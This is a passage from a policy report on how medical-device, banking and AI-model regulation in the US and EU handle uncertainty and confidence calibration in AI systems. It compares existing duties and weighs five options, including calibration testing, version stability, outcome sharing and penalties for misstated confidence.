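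The file would also help the device maker less than it would help FDA. Reviewers might learn that a model is overconfident about drug doses for children, while the company that has to write the device's label does not. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. A developer that sells mostly to software companies and consumers might not think medical customers justify the effort of filing, though device makers could favour suppliers that had filed.

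### Medical agents

FDA treats AI agents separately because they carry out several steps, use other software and give people fewer chances to check the work. Many agents in healthcare are outside its authority. For example, an agent that schedules follow-up visits is probably not a medical device, but one that controls an infusion pump would be.

One of the benchmark elements is for agents and covers whether they plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has returned an error, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. FDA asks whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight, but does not propose separate rules for them.

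### What banks may do with generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that generative AI is still subject to the general expectations for everything a bank does. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

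The exclusion divides similar uses oddly. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' incomes from their payslips, then passes the figures to an ordinary credit model. The guidance covers the credit model and treats the quality of its inputs as part of its risk. If the language model often misread incomes, comparing predicted and actual defaults could reveal a problem but not its cause. Now suppose the bank drops the credit model and asks the language model for each applicant's chance of default. A careful bank would still compare outputs with outcomes, but SR 26-2's advice to do so no longer applies, even though the bank has the same repayment records and the new method is harder to understand.

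When it announced the guidance in April 2026, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not appear to have been published by early December. The request would only collect views, so new guidance would take more time after it was issued.

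PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations. On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier law calls artificial intelligence. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic AI, and its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring, human oversight and supplier risk.

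The OCC tells examiners to judge a system by what could go wrong and how much autonomy it has, more than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Higher-risk uses may call for more independent validation and closer human control. Like FDA's two axes, this approach does not show how accurate or well calibrated a system is.

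The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Banks will probably still prepare answers to the questions they expect from examiners, so the framework may influence them more than its legal status suggests. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have taken a similar step. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

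### What an EU company can demand from its model supplier

A company that builds an emergency patient triage tool on another firm's general-purpose model is the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Once the high-risk duties start, it must declare the tool's accuracy, monitor the tool and correct it if it stops complying, even though it didn't train the model. It has two legal ways to get the information it needs.

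The first is Article 53, which has applied since August 2025. It requires the model's provider to give companies that integrate the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the training data. Test results and calibration are not on the list. The triage company could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing when its confidence is unreliable. The supplier could reply that it has provided everything in the Annex and that the rest is a trade secret.

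Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The triage company could use this agreement to ask for token probabilities, notice before the model changes and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one.

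But the Act doesn't specify the terms, and a small company has little leverage over the few firms that make leading models. The supplier could also prohibit high-risk uses in its terms of service and refuse to negotiate. This duty doesn't take effect until the other high-risk duties do, which is December 2027 for triage tools.

The company could adjust the model's confidence figures without becoming responsible for the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and recalibration takes a tiny fraction of that.

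### Rules for the models themselves

Laws on general-purpose models deal with uncertainty mainly as it relates to severe harm. They address how sure a developer can be that its model won't escape human control or help someone build a weapon, more than how reliable the model's confidence is when it answers a question about tax or medicine.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Uncertainty about severe risk | Confidence in ordinary answers |
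|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | In force | No specific duty | No duty to measure or display it |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Evaluation and risk assessment; the voluntary code adds a safety margin | Only if unreliable answers contribute to a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published summaries of risk assessments | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Not covered |
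| Three proposals in Congress | Not law | Government evaluation of advanced models | Not their main concern |

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of most open-source models are exempt. The Act doesn't require providers to evaluate calibration, so the AI Office might receive accuracy scores but no measure of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

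Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

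### How the EU's code treats uncertainty

The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Most of the leading American developers signed it that summer, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. They can express the estimate as a number, a probability distribution or a position on a scale, and may also use words. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what they don't know. The margin should account for weaknesses in the assessment, safeguards that may not work as expected and improvements in the model's abilities after the tests.

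The margin works much like the one European banks add to their default estimates. Suppose a developer asks 40 volunteers without scientific training to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the developer should not treat it as zero. A bank can calculate its margin from hundreds of past defaults, but a developer has no comparable record of catastrophes. A model might also perform below its real ability because the testers used poor prompts, and a confidence interval does not account for that. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

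The code covers ordinary answers indirectly, by listing a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliability among the properties that can give rise to systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health. If hundreds of millions of people rely on a model for medical advice, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, a developer could reasonably classify that as a systemic risk. But the developer makes the first judgement, and it has little reason to add to its own duties.

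The code is more specific about what happens after release. Signatories monitor their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They update a model's risk report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. A drop in calibration after a model update would trigger a revised risk report only if it undermined the case that the systemic risks were acceptable.

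### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results.

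SB 53 does not require a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty in these summaries, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that announced "no risk" after the 40-volunteer test above could arguably violate this rule, although the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 would not cover a claim by the same developer that its chatbot was "highly reliable" on legal questions, so a misled consumer would have to rely on other laws.

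Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and injuries caused by loss of control of a model. Slightly overconfident medical advice would not normally count as a critical safety incident, even if a model gave it to thousands of people.

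New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It too focuses on severe harm and sets no standard for the confidence a model expresses in its answers.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

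That liability could give developers a financial reason to stop agents from acting on unjustified confidence, for example by making them ask before they delete a customer's files. It would do less to protect someone who acts on a wrong answer, because the person, not the model, takes the harmful action. An evaluator with power to block a release could test calibration as well as dangerous abilities, but poor calibration alone would rarely make a model dangerous enough to block.

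## Could these duties be extended to general-purpose models themselves?

Some of these duties could be extended to general-purpose models. A developer can measure how well its model is calibrated on particular kinds of task, warn customers before changing the model and keep the old version available while they test the new one. But the developer can't promise that answers given with 90% confidence will be right 90% of the time in every product that uses the model, because that depends on who uses each product and what they ask.

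The duties on medical devices and credit models depend on four conditions. The product has a fixed purpose, so people can agree on what counts as a right answer. It serves a defined population, with its own rate of disease or default. Someone can later observe the outcome. Someone also has both the outcome data and the authority to change the model.

| Condition | Diagnostic device | Bank's own credit model | General-purpose model |
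|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | Yes | Yes | No, but the developer can declare some uses |
| Defined population | Yes, though patients differ between hospitals | Yes | No |
| Observable outcomes | Often, if the hospital follows patients up | Yes, for accepted borrowers | For some tasks |
| One party with the data and the authority | No | Yes | Rarely |

The EU AI Act already requires developers to list their models' intended tasks, but a task such as "answering questions" includes questions about both capital cities and drug doses. To be useful for calibration, a declared use would have to be much narrower, such as answering adults' questions in English about the side effects of prescription medicines.

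The lack of a defined population is harder to fix. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer questions about its returns policy, and the answers given with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time. A legal advice service uses the same model, but its 90% confidence answers are right only 70% of the time. If the two companies account for equal numbers of these answers, the average accuracy is 82.5%. A developer that changed every "90%" to "82.5%" would make the model look calibrated overall, but the figure would be wrong by 12.5 percentage points for each company.

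A language model can often distinguish a legal question from one about returns, so the developer could train it to state a different confidence for each. But it can't infer from a patient's symptoms how rare a disease is at a particular clinic. The clinic would have to supply that figure, and someone would have to check that the model used it correctly.

Whether and when an outcome becomes known also depends on the task. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but a person who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor may never report back.

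The fourth condition also fails for many medical devices, because hospitals hold the outcomes and manufacturers control the device. Building a device on another company's model adds a third party. Hall Render points out that the underlying model may determine when the device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version runs, while the manufacturer may have little access to information about that model.

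### Five options

FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices drew more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments concern medical devices, so applying them to general-purpose models in other fields is an extrapolation. In the table, "inference" marks an idea that comes from comparing the existing regimes rather than from a particular published proposal.

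| Option | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep duties at the level of each use | Companies that build or use each product | Published position, close to existing law |
| Publish calibration results for declared uses | Developers | Inference, though published proposals call for similar tests of devices |
| Give notice of updates and keep versions stable | Developers | FDA has asked about this for devices; a general duty is an inference |
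| Share outcome data | Developers and deployers | Published proposals cover device monitoring; the extension is an inference |
| Attach a cost to misstated confidence | Developers | Inference from bank capital rules |

### Keep duties at the level of each use

Under this option, the company that turns a model into a triage tool or a lending system would test, monitor and correct that product, and the model's developer would have no new duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach to evaluation. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, health systems and model developers, objects to "broad claims of generalized 'competency'" and wants FDA to assess the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. It says the evaluation should identify where the device is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainties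 remain.

Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought FDA already had the means to regulate generative AI before and after sale. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted FDA to update its pathways.

The case for use-level rules is strong because purpose, population and outcomes are clearest when a model is put to a particular use. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for suggesting films may be dangerous in one for suggesting drug doses.

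The main objection is that the company responsible for a product may be unable to fix the model inside it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers told FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That would still leave open how to divide responsibility between the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. CTA (2025), which represents technology companies, asked FDA to clarify what it expects of devices that use another company's general-purpose model. In another letter, CTA noted that there were few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative tools in healthcare, or how.

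Who can fix a fault depends on its cause. If a model has learned a wrong drug dose, a device maker can add a filter, but every other company that uses the model will need its own filter until the developer corrects the model. If a device overestimates risk because a clinic has few sick patients, the model may have no fault for the developer to correct, and the clinic or device maker has to adjust its probabilities.

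Use-level rules also miss uses that no company declares. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies were avoiding functions that trigger device rules, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Consumer chatbots are a larger gap. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

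Lawmakers could close this gap and still regulate by use, for example by covering any chatbot that many people consult about their health. But the company that runs a popular chatbot often develops the model too, so the duties would reach developers anyway.

Use-level rules have little track record with generative devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised a generative device. That conflicts with Innolitics's account of UpDoc, unless FDA doesn't count UpDoc as generative because its language model runs on top of a fixed protocol.

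### Publish calibration results for declared uses

Regulators could require developers to publish, for each declared use and each version of a model, how often answers at each level of confidence were right. Developers would also report the number of test questions, the model's settings and the results for each language or other relevant group. A company choosing a model could then see whether anyone had tested the model's confidence on similar work.

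Some researchers favour assessing medical AI more broadly. *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues proposed a pathway similar to doctors' licensing in JAMA Internal Medicine, including rigorous training before release. A licence for a whole field of work might suit a general-purpose model better than approval for a single task. But Yax and colleagues found that good calibration on one set of questions often doesn't carry over to another, which favours the Chamber's task-by-task approach, at least for confidence. Declared uses are a compromise, narrow enough to test but broad enough for many products to share.

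Testing would be expensive but feasible for large developers. If answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, a developer needs to mark about 400 of them to measure their accuracy to within three percentage points. Testing 30 declared uses in each of ten languages would take 120,000 answers for this confidence level alone. Expert marking at $20 per answer would cost $2.4 million per version, or about 0.5% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. A small developer could not afford this, so the duty would need a size threshold or shared public tests.

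The most serious problem is that developers could game the requirements. A developer could train its model on the test questions or declare only uses in which the model does well. It could also make the model report its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find mistakes. Bank regulators already guard against similar cherry-picking of data.

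Several safeguards would make the tests harder to game. An independent tester could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Developers could publish Brier scores along with calibration curves, since a model that always reports the same confidence usually gets a poor Brier score. Regulators could require results for the most common uses, even if the developer would prefer to declare others. A developer could still tune a model to the general style of the tests, so someone would also have to check samples from real use.

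Mandated figures might also lead people to trust a model too much, and in research by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, displaying confidence did not make people's decisions more accurate. This is a good reason to be cautious about requiring every chatbot to display a percentage. It is a weaker argument against publishing test results for companies that build products, because they can use the results to set thresholds without showing users any number. But they might apply a good result to a use that the test didn't cover.

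The Chamber wants FDA to consider both the harm of sending patients to hospital needlessly and the harm of missing emergencies. Calibration results would help with this because a calibration curve shows errors in both directions, while a single accuracy figure may not show which kind is more common.

### Require notice and stable versions

Regulators could require a developer to announce significant updates in advance, publish test results for the old and new versions, and keep the old version available for a fixed period. A change plan could set limits that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA has named PCCPs as one possible way to manage anticipated changes to generative devices. Applying this idea directly to developers, in medicine and elsewhere, is an inference.

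Suppose 5,000 companies use the same model to answer customers' questions, and each receives 1,000 a day. Every company sends the model's answer straight to the customer when the model's stated confidence is at least 90%, and passes the other questions to staff. The developer then releases a version that is more accurate but also more confident.

| Per company, per day | Old version | New version, same threshold | New version, threshold of 97% |
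|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sent straight to customers | 600 | 850 | 700 |
| Wrong answers among them | 30 | 68 | 35 |
| Questions passed to staff | 400 | 150 | 300 |
| Share of all 1,000 questions the model gets right | 81% | 86% | 86% |

The new model is more accurate, yet more than twice as many wrong answers reach customers. Across the 5,000 companies, that is an extra 190,000 wrong answers a day. No company's rules were faulty before the update, and a test that reported only accuracy would have shown only the improvement.

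Without notice, each company would have to discover the problem itself. If the error rate among answers sent to customers rose from 5% to 8%, a company would need to check about 380 of these answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test. At 20 a day, that would take 19 days, during which it would send customers about 720 extra wrong answers. If it was monitoring confidence, it could see on the first day that the share of high-confidence answers had jumped from 60% to 85%, but not whether the extra confidence was justified.

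Now suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice and reports that, in English customer service, the updated model's answers with at least 90% confidence are right 92% of the time instead of 95%. Each company can run both versions on 1,000 recent questions. Suppose one company finds that raising the threshold to 97% restores 95% accuracy among the answers it sends, and that staff still handle 100 fewer questions than before the update. With 700 answers above the new threshold, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 93% to 97%, which is precise enough for many businesses but perhaps not for a hospital.

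A change plan could make this a rule. If a company's plan required at least 94% of answers sent to customers to be correct, the new version would fail at the old threshold and pass at the new one. For a medical device, this would work only if the FDA accepted a plan based on a test.

Stable versions would also prevent many submissions to FDA. If 200 of the 5,000 companies made medical devices and FDA required each to get authorisation, one update could produce 200 submissions. If makers could keep the old version for a year, they could skip some updates and test several changes together.

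Developers could reasonably object that old versions take up computing capacity and may have security flaws or behave dangerously. A duty to keep them could leave patients with a worse model. An exception for urgent safety fixes would address much of this objection, provided the developer notified customers at once and published the test results soon afterwards. Without some limit on the exception, a developer could call every update urgent.

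Voluntary arrangements, such as FDA's suggested master file, may not go far enough. Brigid Bondoc of Morrison Foerster told MedTech Dive that the idea resembles a file in which a drug capsule's maker discloses its secret ingredients to FDA. But a language model may change much more often than a capsule, so its file would need frequent updates, which a voluntary scheme could not guarantee. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, thinks FDA may also rely heavily on companies for updates to monitor how generative devices change after they go on sale.

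### Make developers and deployers share outcome data

Regulators could require deployers to grade a random sample of answers and send the results to the developer or an independent body. Each record would need only the model's version, the declared use, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The developer would send pooled results back to deployers and correct faults that appeared across many of them.

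In the customer service example, if each company marked one of the answers it sent to customers each day, the pool would contain 5,000 marked answers on the first day. About 250 would be wrong under the old version and 400 under the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. Together, the companies could detect the problem in one day, while each would have needed 19 days on its own.

When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, according to Healthcare Dive. Device companies preferred the existing rules. Requiring deployers to share outcomes with the developer of a general-purpose model would go further than any of these positions.

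Deployers have good reasons to resist marking answers and sending the results to developers. Marking takes staff time, and records about patients or borrowers are sensitive. A company may also fear that its data will help a developer that competes with it. Sending four fields instead of whole conversations would reduce the risks to privacy and trade secrets, but the deployer's staff would still have to read the conversations and decide which answers were right.

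The American Hospital Association suggested that letting makers submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance, according to 24x7. Regulators could similarly offer a company quicker review of model updates if it contributed outcome data. Hospitals would need a separate incentive, because they would do much of the work but the quicker review would go to the company.

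Pooling results has limits even if every deployer takes part. An average across thousands of deployers can hide a serious problem at a few of them, so each still has to compare its own results with the pool. Long answers and advice may have no agreed outcome to report. And if only large companies could afford to mark answers carefully, their customers would dominate the data.

### Attach a cost to misstated confidence

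Bank capital rules make a trading model more expensive to use when trading losses exceed its forecasts too often. A regulator or a contract could do something similar for language models. Suppose a developer declares that, in a certain use, its model is wrong no more than 5% of the time when it answers with at least 90% confidence. An independent body checks 400 such answers each quarter, and the developer pays a penalty if 30 or more are wrong. The developer would pay in about 2% of quarters if the model's true error rate were 5%, and in about two thirds of quarters if it were 8%.

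A penalty of this kind would encourage the developer to understate the model's confidence. If the model labelled most answers "60% sure", few mistakes would count towards the penalty, and users would have to check answers that were nearly always right. Banks can similarly overstate their forecast losses, but they then have to hold more capital. A developer would need a comparable reason not to understate confidence.

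Basing the penalty on the Brier score would remove this incentive for any given answer. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.200 |
| 80% | 0.160 |
| 95% | 0.183 |

A model gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its confidence honestly. But it can also improve its average score by refusing hard questions, so the regulator would have to count refusals. Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are, so a developer whose customers ask hard medical questions could face a larger penalty than one whose customers ask about parcel deliveries, even if both models were perfectly calibrated. The regulator would have to compare models on the same questions or base the penalty only on the gap between confidence and accuracy.

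Kalai and colleagues propose a milder version of the idea, in which the main benchmarks would deduct points for wrong answers. Developers would lose prestige instead of money. This version would be easier to introduce, since the organisations that run benchmarks could adopt it without new legislation.

Developers have a strong case against a financial penalty for errors in real use. A trading desk produces one profit or loss a day on positions the bank chose, whereas a developer doesn't choose its customers' users and may not know who they are. Limiting the penalty to declared uses would make it fairer, but a developer could then avoid it by declaring nothing or by having its model output no confidence estimates. Banks can't avoid their penalty as easily, because they need permission to use their own capital models and must hold capital under a standard formula if they lose that permission.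 A penalty for developers would need a similar fallback, such as barring a model from high-risk uses until someone had tested its confidence estimates in those uses.
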